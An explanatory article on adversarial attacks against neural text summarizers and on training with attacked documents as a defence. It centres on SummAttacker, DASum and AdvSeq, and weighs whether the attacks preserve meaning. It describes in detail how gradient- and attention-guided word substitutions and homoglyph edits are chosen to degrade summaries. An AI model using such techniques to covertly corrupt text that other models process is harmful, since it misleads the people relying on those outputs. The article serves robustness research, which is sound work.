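# Adversarial data augmentation for text summarizers: robustness and its effect on clean inputs

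## Summarizers, altered documents and how performance is measured

Automatic text summarizers are computer programs that shorten a document to its main content. Extractive summarizers build the summary from sentences in the document. Abstractive summarizers write it word by word and may use words that aren't in the document. Since the mid-2010s, the leading abstractive summarizers have been neural networks trained on large collections of documents paired with summaries written by people.

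A misspelling or synonym that a human reader would pass over sometimes makes these networks produce a wrong summary where they would otherwise have produced a correct one. One remedy is adversarial data augmentation, in which developers use an algorithm to choose changes to training documents that are meant to mislead the model, then train the model to produce the original summary anyway. Related methods alter the numbers inside the network instead of the words. Training on altered text might make the model worse at summarizing ordinary text, which is most of what a summarizer receives. Much of the evidence comes from models of 2022 and 2023. The main source is *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a word-substitution attack, SummAttacker, and a defence, DASum. Its models are far behind current large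 language models, so the scores are only of historical interest.

### How a summarizer learns

These studies usually start with BART, a network that Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) released from Facebook AI. It consists of an encoder that processes the document and a decoder that writes the summary.

A tokenizer cuts the document into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The network looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers learned in training (1,024 of them in the large version of BART). The embeddings then pass through twelve encoder layers. Each layer replaces every token's vector with a new one that mixes in information from the tokens on both sides. These intermediate vectors are called hidden states. The decoder also has twelve layers, but it works from left to right, so each position has access only to the summary tokens before it.

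Attention connects the two halves. At step $t$ the decoder computes a query vector $q_t$, and every document token supplies a key and a value, stacked in the matrices $K$ and $V$. The decoder receives

$$a_t V, \qquad a_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_t K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and softmax turns the raw matches into positive weights that add up to one. So the decoder gets a weighted average of the document's values, with most of the weight on the tokens that best match the query. An attacker can use the same weights to guess which words the summary depends on.

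BART's pre-training has nothing to do with summaries. Lewis and colleagues masked 30% of the tokens in each document, shuffled the sentences and trained the network to restore the original. Fine-tuning continues the training on undamaged documents with their reference summaries, the human-written texts that serve as the right answer. The objective is the negative log-likelihood of the reference:

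$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}; \theta).$$

Here $x$ is the document, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the reference summary and $\theta$ is the network's weights. Suppose the network gives the four tokens of a short reference probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The terms of the loss are then 0.22, 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30, which sum to about 3.3, and the token with probability 0.1 accounts for more than two thirds of the total. In practice Lewis and colleagues smoothed the target slightly (by 0.1), which reduces the benefit of raising a token's probability all the way to 1.

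The earlier tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ come from the reference summary in training but from the decoder's own output at test time, as *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) explains for an earlier summarizer. Using the reference tokens in training lets the loss split into one term per token, as *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (Rush, Chopra and Weston, 2015) notes. However, it also means that fine-tuning never trains the decoder to continue after a mistake. If an altered document causes one wrong word early in the summary, the later words build on it.

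BART is not robust to a few changed words, even though it was pre-trained to restore corrupted text. A likely reason is that the corruption in pre-training was random and BART was trained to reconstruct the original text, whereas an attacker chooses which words to change and BART has to summarize the result.

### What makes an altered document adversarial

An attacker can change an image by amounts too small to see, but Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, point out that people notice a changed character or word far more readily. Adversarial examples for text therefore have to be defined by meaning. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that an adversarial example should keep the meaning of the source text while destroying the meaning of the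 target, the text that the model produces. For a summarizer, the source is the document and the target is the summary. The source must keep its meaning because if an edit reverses what a document states, the correct summary changes too, and a model that follows the edit has made no error.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Precisely the Point*, adopted this definition for summarization. Their opening example shows how hard it is to satisfy. BART correctly summarized a news item about a light aircraft that crashed in Yorkshire without injuring anyone. When Wu and colleagues changed "aeroplane" to "aeroplanes" and "injuries" to "accident", BART reported that two aeroplanes had crashed and that one had landed safely on its roof. The roof is invented, but the second aeroplane is less clearly an error, since the plural suggests more than one and "no accident" conflicts with the rest of the story.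 Some of Chen and colleagues' substitutions also change the meaning of the text. For example, "government" became "party" in a sentence about Barack Obama's economic policies, and "wildfire" became "bonfire".

Both teams checked for lost meaning. Wu and colleagues used a classifier that judges whether the altered sentences still follow from the originals, and their altered documents scored 83.6 out of 100. So edits that changed the facts probably caused some of the damage that studies attribute to fragile models. To separate the two causes, Michel and colleagues suggested adding the similarity between the original and altered source to the proportional loss in output quality, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A sum above 1 means that the attack damaged the output more than the input.

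Accidental noise differs from an attack in how the edits are chosen. To make a noisy test set, Chen and colleagues replaced words with misspellings from a table of errors that people had really made ("conference" becomes "confecence", for instance). The model had no influence on which words changed. An attack uses the model to choose edits that hurt its performance, and those edits can also be typos. In one attack, Michel and colleagues swapped letters inside the words where this would most raise the model's error. Tests with noise therefore estimate how well a summarizer handles careless writing, while tests with attacks estimate something nearer its worst-case performance.

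In general form, the attacker looks for

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'} \; -\log P(y \mid x'; \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(x', x) \le \epsilon .$$

The attack maximizes the training loss from above by changing the document while the weights stay fixed. $R$ measures how much of the document has changed, and $\epsilon$ is the attack budget, the largest share of tokens that the attack may change. Chen and colleagues set it at 5% for long news articles, or about 35 words in a 700-word article. Each word has many possible substitutes, so there are too many combinations to try them all, and practical attacks use a greedy search instead.

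The formula's budget limits how many words can change, but not how much each change affects the document's meaning. The attack also raises the loss on the reference summary, which usually but not necessarily makes the generated summary worse.

### The test collections

Three collections of news text supply most of the results.

| Dataset | Input | Average input length | Reference summary | Training pairs |
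|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | First sentence of an article | 31 words (Rush and colleagues); 70 words (Chen and colleagues) | Headline, about 8 words | About 4 million |
| CNN/DailyMail | Whole article | 781 tokens (See and colleagues); 700 words (Chen and colleagues) | 3 or 4 sentences, 56 tokens | 287,226 |
| XSum | BBC article without its introductory sentence | 431 words | That sentence, about 23 words | 204,045 |

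The two figures for the length of Gigaword inputs conflict. Rush and colleagues, who set up the task, measured an average of 31.3 words. Chen and colleagues give 70, yet a sample sentence that appears in both papers, about ministers from Europe and the Mediterranean, has 25. Chen and colleagues let their attack change one word per Gigaword input and describe that as 1% of the tokens, but in a 31-word sentence it is about 3%.

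*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, which was designed as a task that copying could not solve. About 36% of the words in its summaries do not appear in the article, compared with 17% for CNN and DailyMail. For pairs of adjacent words, the figures are 83% and about 54%.

### Scoring a summary

The standard score is ROUGE, introduced in *ROUGE* (2004), which counts the units that a generated summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

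Lin (2004) gives a neat example. Let the reference be "police killed the gunman", and compare the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each shares three of its four words with the reference, so ROUGE-1 is 0.75 for both. Each shares one of three word pairs ("the gunman"), so ROUGE-2 is 0.33 for both. Only ROUGE-L separates them: the longest common sequence is "police the gunman" for the first candidate, which gives 0.75, and "the gunman" for the second, which gives 0.5. A summary that reports the wrong person dead can thus tie with a correct one on two of the three measures. (Candidate and reference are equally long here. In general, papers report F1, which balances the share of the reference that the summary covers against the share of the summary that matches, and they multiply it by 100.)

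Copying the first three sentences of a CNN/DailyMail article gives a ROUGE-1 score of 40.42, while Lewis and colleagues reported 44.16 for BART. On XSum, copying the article's first remaining sentence gives 16.30, and BART scores 45.14. BART beats copying by less than four points on CNN/DailyMail, so a one-point change there is considerable. But very small changes may be noise, because See and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval of their own CNN/DailyMail scores at up to 0.25 points either way, not counting variation between training runs.

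BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) does not require identical words. It computes a vector for every token in context, matches each token to the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities, so "consumers prefer imported cars" can get credit for matching "people like foreign cars". Raw scores fall in a narrow range. Every model in Chen and colleagues' main test on attacked documents scored between 87 and 89, so a one-point difference there is not small.

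FactCC and QuestEval compare the summary with the document itself. FactCC is based on textual entailment, meaning that one text follows from another. QuestEval generates questions and checks whether the summary and the document support the same answers. Wu and colleagues reported both because earlier research had found such measures unreliable.

A fall in ROUGE alone can overstate the harm done by an attack. If the attack changes "attorney" to "barrister" and the model faithfully writes "barrister", the summary overlaps less with the reference, which still has "attorney". Wu and colleagues compute their factual scores against the altered document, where "barrister" is correct.

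### Three questions about robustness

A claim that a training method makes a summarizer "more robust" may mean that the score on attacked documents rose, or that the drop (the clean score minus the attacked score) shrank. Neither shows how the method affected the clean score, which has to be compared with that of the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. The attacked score is the clean score minus the drop, but the three can change in almost any combination. The ROUGE-1 scores below are invented.

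| Training | Clean | Attacked | Drop | Drop as share of clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 34 | 6 | 15.0% |
| Method A | 48 | 41 | 7 | 14.6% |
| Method B | 38 | 36 | 2 | 5.3% |
| Method C | 33 | 32 | 1 | 3.0% |

Method A gives better summaries of every kind of document than ordinary training does, but its score drops more under attack, so by that measure it doesn't make the summarizer less sensitive. Michel and colleagues prefer the proportional drop because it allows comparison between models with different starting scores. Measured that way, Method A is very slightly less sensitive than ordinary training.

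Method B scores two points lower than ordinary training on clean documents and two points higher on attacked ones, so it raises the average score only when more than half of the incoming documents are attacked. Few summarizers work under such conditions. Method C has the smallest drop in the table, but it scores lower than ordinary training on both clean and attacked documents. Because a program that prints the same sentence for every document has a drop of zero, a small drop alone doesn't show that a summarizer is good.

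Michel and colleagues trained translation models on altered sentences and measured quality by the overlap of character sequences with a reference translation. For German to English, the ordinary model scored 49.30 on clean text and lost 24.9% of its score under a letter-swapping attack. Training only on sentences altered by unrestricted word substitution, which often changed the meaning, lowered the clean score to 46.15 and raised the loss slightly, to 26.2%. Training that gave equal weight to original and letter-swapped sentences cut the loss to 20.2%, with a clean score of 49.14. For Czech to English, the same method cut the loss from 24.1% to 20.4% and raised the clean score from 44.21 to 44.57.

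## How attacked and noisy documents are made

Attacking a summarizer involves choosing which words to change and what to replace them with. SummAttacker bases both choices on values from inside the network, so it is a white-box attack, meaning it needs access to the model's weights. Wu and colleagues built two attacks, one to train their method, AdvSeq, and one to test it. Adding noise requires only a table of spelling errors and no access to the model.

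### SummAttacker step by step

SummAttacker combines two earlier ideas. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, used a language model to generate replacement words for attacks on text classifiers. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, used a gradient to choose among such candidates. They picked the positions to attack at random, whereas Chen and colleagues use attention to pick them in SummAttacker.

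SummAttacker finds the document token with the highest attention weight across all decoder steps and attacks the word that contains it. (BART computes these weights in each of its twelve decoder layers, and Chen and colleagues do not specify which layer's weights they use.) SummAttacker does not replace the names of people or places, because that would change the facts, but it can replace organisation names, dates, numbers and job titles.

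Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of word matters, using a different ranking. They ranked words by how far the classifier's score for the right answer fell when each word was masked. Their classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, and it was right 85.1% of the time before the attack. Attacking the most important words first cut its accuracy to 7.9%. Attacking words in random order still cut it to 20.2%, and attacking the least important first cut it to 27.2%, though both of these attacks changed more words.

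SummAttacker then finds replacements for the chosen word by giving BART the unmasked document and taking the K = 10 most probable predictions at that word's position. Li and colleagues leave the word visible because the predictions then tend to be closer to it in meaning. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. For a word that spans several tokens, SummAttacker combines the predictions for each token and keeps the ten most probable combinations. It then uses dictionaries to remove antonyms and stop words (very common words such as "the").

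A larger K makes the attack stronger. Every summarizer that Chen and colleagues tested scored lower as K rose, but the time and memory needed also rose, and they settled on a K of ten.

The last step picks one word from the remaining set $\mathcal{V}_K$:

$$w'_i = \arg\max_{w \in \mathcal{V}_K} \cos\big(e(w) - e(w_i),\, -g\big), \qquad g = \nabla_{e(w_i)} \log P(y \mid x; \theta).$$

Here $w_i$ is the original word and $e$ maps a word to its embedding. The gradient $g$ points in the direction that makes the reference summary $y$ more probable, so $-g$ points in the direction in which the training loss rises fastest. Replacing $w_i$ with $w$ shifts the embedding by $e(w) - e(w_i)$. The cosine is 1 when this shift and $-g$ point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

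A two-dimensional example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. Suppose "attorney" has the embedding (2, 1), $-g$ is (0.6, 0.8), and three candidates remain.

| Candidate | Embedding | Shift from "attorney" | Cosine with $-g$ | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lawyer | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| counsel | (4, 1) | (2, 0) | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| barrister | (2.3, 1.4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 1.0 | +0.5 |

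For "barrister", the dot product of the shift and $-g$ is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5. The shift has length 0.5 and $-g$ has length 1, so the cosine is 0.5 / (0.5 × 1) = 1. SummAttacker therefore chooses "barrister".

The last column holds the products before division by the lengths. These products estimate how much the loss would change. By that estimate, "counsel" would raise the loss more than twice as much, but the cosine ignores the length of a shift. This may matter little in practice, because the gradient describes the loss only near the original word, so the estimate for a long shift is unreliable.

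Chen and colleagues do not describe generating a new summary to check that the attack made it worse. SummAttacker relies on the gradient instead, which makes it fast. Computing that gradient requires the reference summary, so an outsider could not easily use SummAttacker against a deployed summarizer, where no reference exists. It is better understood as a way to produce hard test and training documents.

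### AdvSwap and the attack that tests AdvSeq

AdvSwap makes altered documents while a model is training, so it must use little compute. It computes the gradient of the loss at every token's embedding in one backward pass, then ranks the tokens by the length of that gradient. A long gradient means a small change to the embedding would affect the loss a lot. For summarization, AdvSwap replaces each of the top 15% of tokens with a nearby token in the embedding space, using the same cosine rule as SummAttacker.

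No language model checks whether the new tokens fit, and the results look rough. In an XSum article about a boy who lost the sight in one eye at a school rehearsal, "struck by a girl holding a wand" became "strike girls holding a Wand", "accident" became "accidents", and "be named" became "been named". Most such swaps preserve the original meaning, as Wu and colleagues say. But the judge in the case had found the girl "not likely to behave in an inappropriate way", and AdvSwap changed this to "not likely behaves InAn Way", losing the word "inappropriate".

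Wu and colleagues used a slower attack to test finished models. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's score for the reference summary falls. It then tries to replace the words one by one, starting with the word whose deletion lowered the score most. For each word, it tries the ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space, generates a new summary each time, and keeps the first neighbour that lowers the summary's BLEU score. (BLEU is a standard score for machine translation and, like ROUGE, counts the word sequences that an output shares with a reference.) The search ends when BLEU reaches zero or when the document differs from the original by more than 30 character edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character.

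| | SummAttacker | AdvSwap | AdvSeq's test attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which words | Highest decoder attention | Longest loss gradient | Largest effect when deleted |
| Candidates | Ten predictions from a language model | Neighbours in embedding space | Ten nearest neighbours in embedding space |
| Choice of replacement | Best match with the gradient | Best match with the gradient | First that lowers BLEU |
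| Limit | One word (Gigaword) or 5% of tokens (CNN/DailyMail) | 15% of tokens | 30 character edits |
| New summaries generated | None | None | Up to ten per word |

The test attack takes by far the most computation. An average XSum article has 431 words, so the attack runs the model 431 times to rank them before it changes anything. However, it also confirms that every change it keeps affects the summary.

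A limit on character edits allows small changes of spelling or number more readily than synonyms, which are usually spelled very differently from the original word. Changing "trial" to "experiment" takes eight edits, while adding an "s" to "aeroplane" takes one. The limit does not stop a small edit from changing the meaning, as replacing "not" with "now" would.

### The damage to BART

Wu and colleagues ran the test attack on 2,000 XSum articles, using a BART model that they had fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

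| Score | Clean | Attacked | Drop | Drop as share of clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 35.96 | 32.83 | 3.13 | 8.7% |
| FactCC | 16.74 | 14.18 | 2.56 | 15.3% |
| QuestEval | 43.46 | 41.20 | 2.26 | 5.2% |

All three drops are statistically significant. (The paper's text puts the fall in QuestEval at 5.67%, but its scores give 5.2%.)

ROUGE-L was almost bound to fall, because the attack keeps only changes that lower BLEU, a similar measure. The search did not use FactCC or QuestEval, and both compare the summary with the altered document, so their drops are better evidence that BART made more factual errors. This evidence is not conclusive, because both scores rely on neural networks, which strange wording in the document may also make less accurate. FactCC scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Elsewhere in the same paper, ordinary BART scores 23.64 on clean XSum articles,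 almost seven points higher than here.

Some of the errors are plainly the model's own. One XSum article reported that an internet court had opened in Hangzhou. In the attacked version the first "Hangzhou" was gone, "trial" had become "experiment" and "people" had become "public". BART had correctly placed the court in China, but now it wrote that a court in South Korea had opened its doors. The attacked article still mentioned Hangzhou, Beijing and China. (The original summary was not flawless either, since it put the court in "the world's largest city".)

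On average, the attack looks less alarming under Michel and colleagues' test, which it passes only if source similarity and the proportional loss in output quality sum to more than 1. The altered articles scored 0.836 for agreement with the originals. Adding this to the loss in ROUGE-L gives 0.92, and adding it to the loss in FactCC gives 0.99, so the attack fails on both measures. These scores measure different things, so the sums are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the attack damaged the articles about as much as it damaged the summaries.

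### Noise from a table of spelling errors

To make their noisy test documents, Chen and colleagues used a table of errors from Belinkov and Bisk's *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017). Belinkov and Bisk wanted to test translation on realistic mistakes but had no collection of misspelled texts with translations, so they collected the mistakes separately and inserted them into clean text.

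The French errors came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, the German ones from Wikipedia revisions and language learners, and the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. They were compiled into tables that list words with the wrong forms people had written for them, about two and a half per word on average. To make a text noisy, a program looks up each word and replaces it with one of its wrong forms, chosen at random. Words without an entry stay unchanged. The French table has 65,156 words and the German one only 1,344, yet each covers roughly 40% of the words in running text, because common words make up so much of it. Coverage is worse for longer words, and the German table could alter only 25% of words with more than four letters.

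Belinkov and Bisk describe tables for French, German and Czech, but the news stories in Gigaword are in English, and Chen and colleagues do not explain where their English entries came from. They replaced varying percentages of the words in the Gigaword test set. In one of their noisy sentences, overcrowding and "lick of illumination" at a Zambian stadium led to a stampede that killed a number of "sokker fun" after an "africa coop" match. Three of these errors ("lick", "fun" and "coop") are correctly spelled words with the wrong meaning, so a spelling checker that looks at words one by one would miss them. A reader can still tell from the context that the writer meant "lack", "fans" and "cup".

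Belinkov and Bisk also made artificial errors, such as swapping two neighbouring letters or replacing a letter with one from an adjacent key. One German-to-English model scored 34.79 BLEU on clean text, 14.02 with natural errors, 9.25 with swapped letters and 6.40 with keyboard slips. These scores don't show that natural errors are easier to handle, because natural errors affected about 40% of the words, while keyboard slips affected every word. A summarizer's score on noisy documents is therefore hard to interpret without the share of words that contained errors.

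### Whether attacked documents keep their meaning

Chen and colleagues asked three PhD students to rate 100 original and 100 attacked documents from 1 to 5. They also measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a text into a single vector. The cosine between two vectors indicates how similar the texts are.

| Dataset | Semantic score, original | Semantic score, attacked | Grammar, original | Grammar, attacked | Similarity |
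|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 0.96 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.94 |

The raters agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.54 for meaning and 0.48 for grammar (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

These ratings are less reassuring than they look, because the students probably judged whether each text made sense by itself. If they had judged whether it kept the meaning of the original, an unaltered document should have scored 5, not 4.4. Chen and colleagues followed the procedure of Li and colleagues, who also mixed original and altered texts and whose original texts scored only 3.9 and 4.1. A rater who never saw the original word, "government", would have no reason to mark down a sentence in which Obama asks voters to support his "party's" economic policies, because the sentence makes sense.

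Raters' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argue that people call two texts similar if they differ by only a few words, even when those words matter. They instead asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, and set the passing average at 4 out of 5 ("agree"). Two well-known attacks meant to substitute synonyms scored 3.28 and 2.70. One of them turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

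Morris and colleagues then tightened the stronger attack's similarity thresholds and added a grammar check. On film reviews, the average rating rose from 3.41 to 4.06, while the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. The classifier had seemed fragile mostly because of changes that the stricter rules excluded. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues repeated their attacks on summarizers under comparable rules, so nobody knows how much of the damage would remain.

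Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, went further and highlighted the changed word for their raters. The raters scored how far they agreed that the meaning survived, with 5 out of 7 standing for "somewhat agree". When they saw the surrounding text, substitutions by BERT-Attack, the method from which SummAttacker takes its candidates, averaged 2.55, and only 7% reached 5. Hauser and colleagues called an attack valid only if every substitution in it scored at least 5, and estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks by the four methods they tested were invalid.

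SummAttacker probably does better than that, because it takes 10 candidates where BERT-Attack took 48, always filters out antonyms, and changes only one word in a Gigaword sentence. In a long article, though, errors accumulate. If each substitution had an independent 90% chance of keeping the meaning, all 35 substitutions in a 700-word article would keep it only 2.5% of the time. Most of these changes in meaning wouldn't affect the article's summary, but SummAttacker targets the words that receive the most attention.

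The candidate words for synonym substitution are usually not synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked candidate lists against WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. Of the top 30 predictions that the language model BERT made with the original word visible, an average of 0.14 were synonyms in the right sense, 0.58 were synonyms in some other sense, and 28 were neither synonyms, antonyms nor forms of the same word. The 30 nearest neighbours in an embedding space built to separate synonyms from antonyms were hardly better, with an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense. This is a strict test, since a word can preserve the meaning of a sentence without being listed as a synonym, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the remaining words.

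Chiang and Lee also tested the Universal Sentence Encoder. Replacing words with antonyms gave almost the same similarity as replacing them with synonyms. Even with ten words replaced by random common ones, similarity stayed at about 0.8. SummAttacker's 0.96 and 0.94 are therefore weak evidence, especially for long articles in which 95% of the tokens are unchanged. *Seq2Sick* (2018), an older attack on summarizers, used an even weaker check, which a swap between "government" and "party" would also pass. It counted how often the attack changed the sentiment of a sentence, which happened in only 2.2% of cases.

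Newer attacks can also fail to preserve meaning. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human judges found that 7% of the attacked texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The paper suggests that replacements from masked language models caused many of the changes in meaning. Nearly all of these texts came from attacks on an adversarially trained classifier, which may have forced cruder edits. *perturber*, a tool from October 2026, does better. A large language model judged that 74% of its word-level changes and 100% of its formatting changes kept the meaning.

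### What individual substitutions show

Substitutions differ in ways that averages don't show. In a sentence about the trial of Zacarias Moussaoui, Chen and colleagues' attack changed his defence "attorney" to "barrister". The word is out of place in an American court, but it still means a lawyer who argues cases. BART wrote that Moussaoui had been removed from court after rejecting "defense barris". If it had written "barrister", the lower ROUGE score would have been unfair, but the model did fail here because "barris" is not a word.

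Replacing "government" with "party" slightly changed whose policies Obama was defending, but BART also introduced an error of its own. In its summary, Obama urged voters to back the "gop", the Republican Party, which opposed him, and nothing in the altered sentence supports that. Chen and colleagues found that "party" occurs together with "gop" six times as often as "government" does, so BART seems to have reproduced an association from its training data. They also examined 50 summaries that had got worse under attack and found that the replacement words were on average four times rarer than the originals. Both findings suggest that unfamiliar wording is a cause of the errors, but the 50 cases were chosen because the summary got worse, so they can't show how often rare words do no harm.

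The change from "wildfire" to "bonfire" is the hardest to defend, because people light bonfires on purpose and usually keep them under control. A model trained with SSTIA, a competing augmentation method, summarized the altered story as winds pushing a "bonfire" towards a "california" ski resort. The summary wrongly added "california", since Sun Valley is in Idaho, but "bonfire" came from the document. Chen and colleagues' own model wrote "wildfire", which agrees with the reference summary and is a sensible guess about a fire that forced hundreds of families from their homes. However, the model departed from its source, which no longer contained that word.

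Other edits are harmless and cause only harmless changes in the summary. When "spokesman" became "spokesperson" in a story about the Philippine president, Fidel Ramos, the SSTIA model changed its summary from "philippine president may need heart surgery" to "ramos may need heart surgery". Both summaries are correct, but the second gets a lower ROUGE score because it shares fewer words with the reference.

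An attack can change the characters a summarizer receives without changing what a human reader sees. *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (2024) includes attacks with homoglyphs, characters that look the same as ordinary letters but have different codes. In one case, the attack replaced the word "save" with an identical-looking version, and the summarizer dropped the entire sentence from its summary.

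## Training on attacked documents

The simplest defence against an attack is to train on attacked documents as well as the originals. Each attacked version $\hat{x}$ of a training document $x$ keeps the original reference summary $y$. In an example from Chen and colleagues, someone told CNN that some reports were "completely wrong" and "unwarranted". The attacked copy replaces these words with "totally untrue" and "unproven", and the summary stays the same.

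### The losses and the training loop

Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_o = -\log P(y \mid x; \theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_e = -\log P(y \mid \hat{x}; \theta).$$

$\mathcal{L}_o$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the same loss on the attacked document. Chen and colleagues print both without the minus signs. This must be a slip, because minimizing $\log P$ itself would make the reference summary less likely. In outline, the procedure is:

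```
fine-tune BART on the original pairs (x, y)
for each pair (x, y):
    x_adv = SummAttacker(fine-tuned BART, x, y)
    store (x, x_adv, y)

start again from pre-trained BART
for each batch of stored (x, x_adv, y):
    add spelling errors to x and x_adv
    loss = -log P(y | x) - log P(y | x_adv)
    update the weights to reduce the loss
```

DASum adds two more losses, which involve altered decoder inputs and differences between the model's predictions.

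Chen and colleagues started from the large version of BART and kept the original documents in the training set. The attack budget was 1% of the tokens (one word) for Gigaword and 5% for CNN/DailyMail. Adding one attacked copy of each document doubles the training set to about 8 million pairs for Gigaword and 574,452 for CNN/DailyMail.

They also added natural spelling errors at a rate of 30% to both the original and the attacked documents, but didn't explain whether this means 30% of the words or 30% of the documents. The difference matters for clean scores because if every document had errors in 30% of its words, the model would never train on a fully clean document, even though the original data stayed in the training set.

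Keeping the original reference has the side effect of training the model to reverse the attack's word changes. When an attack changes "attorney" to "barrister", the reference still contains "attorney", so the model becomes more likely to write "attorney" when it encounters "barrister". This is harmless if the words are true synonyms. It also raises ROUGE on attacked test documents, because their references keep the original words too. But if the attack changes the meaning, the model learns to write summaries that contradict the document. That may be why DASum wrote "wildfire" about a fire described as a "bonfire" in the altered story.

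### Fixed and regenerated attacks

SummAttacker chooses words using the model's attention weights and gradients, both of which change during training. Developers can attack a finished model once and train a new model on the results (fixed, or offline, attacks), or keep attacking the current model throughout training (regenerated, or online, attacks). With fixed attacks, the model may learn to handle the substitutions in its training data but remain weak against others. By the end of training, the attacked documents may be only slightly harder for it than randomly altered ones.

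Chen and colleagues seem to have used fixed attacks. They describe attacking "a trained summarization model" and mention the resources required for the "augmented dataset construction process", but they don't state that they made the attacks only once. AdvSeq, by contrast, regenerates its altered documents at every training step. Wu and colleagues compute the gradient on the original example, use it to build the altered versions, and compute a second gradient on those. They update the weights with both gradients.

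The clearest comparison of fixed and regenerated attacks comes from tasks other than summarization. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) trained models to classify film reviews and to answer yes/no questions about a passage. Their main attack searched for harmful combinations of synonyms, replacing up to 10% of the words. To train on regenerated attacks, they took half of each batch from the training set and generated the other half by attacking the current model. In the table, attacked accuracy is the share of examples that the model got right and that neither of two test attacks could turn into an error.

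| Training | Reviews: clean | Reviews: attacked | Reviews: training time | Questions: clean | Questions: attacked | Questions: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.4% | 41.2% | 1× | 84.5% | 50.0% | 1× |
| Fixed attacks | 93.7% | 54.3% | 60× | 85.8% | 62.3% | 63× |
| Regenerated attacks | 94.2% | 78.9% | 271× | 86.5% | 68.7% | 216× |

On film reviews, regenerated attacks raised accuracy under attack almost three times as much as fixed ones did, without lowering clean accuracy. On a third task, which used single sentences from film reviews, the difference was small (84.6% with fixed attacks and 85.3% with regenerated ones). Those sentences averaged only 28 possible altered versions, whereas the full reviews had about $10^{64}$. One stored attack covers a much smaller share of the possible versions of a long text, so regeneration may matter more for CNN/DailyMail articles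 than for Gigaword sentences.

*SemRoDe* (2024), another study of classifiers, found no significant improvement from regenerating attacks in each pass through the training data. But its method also trains the model to represent original and attacked texts similarly, which may make fresh attacks less necessary. The study also tested plain training on a fixed set of attacked film reviews, equal to a tenth of the training data. With this training, BERT's accuracy under the same attack fell from 13.8% to 11.8%, while that of RoBERTa, a related model, rose from 12.0% to 21.4%. Adding a fixed set of attacked texts may therefore not help, even against the attack that produced them.

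The main argument for fixed attacks is that they take less computation. *AdvSumm* (2025), which applies adversarial training to bias in summaries, calls attacks that query the model repeatedly "infeasible" for text generation, because the model has to run once for every token it writes. That claim is too strong, since a model can score an existing reference summary in a single run. But the training times in the table show how slow repeated searches are even for classifiers. SummAttacker's attacks would take less computation to regenerate because it uses gradients instead of a search.

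### Rare words as an explanation

Chen and colleagues attribute part of the damage from attacks to rare words, because the replacement words in their 50 damaged cases were on average four times rarer than the originals. If BART handles rare words badly, training on documents that contain more of them should help. This explanation fits less well with the error in which "party" led BART to write "gop", because "party" is a common word in news.

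In the paper's abstract, the weakness is "poor understanding of infrequent words", but in the abstract on the publisher's web page, it is "low diversity of the training inputs". These explanations suggest different remedies. Varied paraphrases of any kind would make the training documents more diverse, but only paraphrases with unusual words would teach the model to handle such words.

The 50 cases are inconclusive without a comparison with harmless attacks, because word-substitution attacks nearly always make a text's wording rarer. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) used this pattern to detect attacks. In *Less is More* (2023), Lu, Liu and colleagues ran six attacks on three kinds of classifier and found that 91% of the altered texts that fooled a classifier had a lower average word frequency than the originals.

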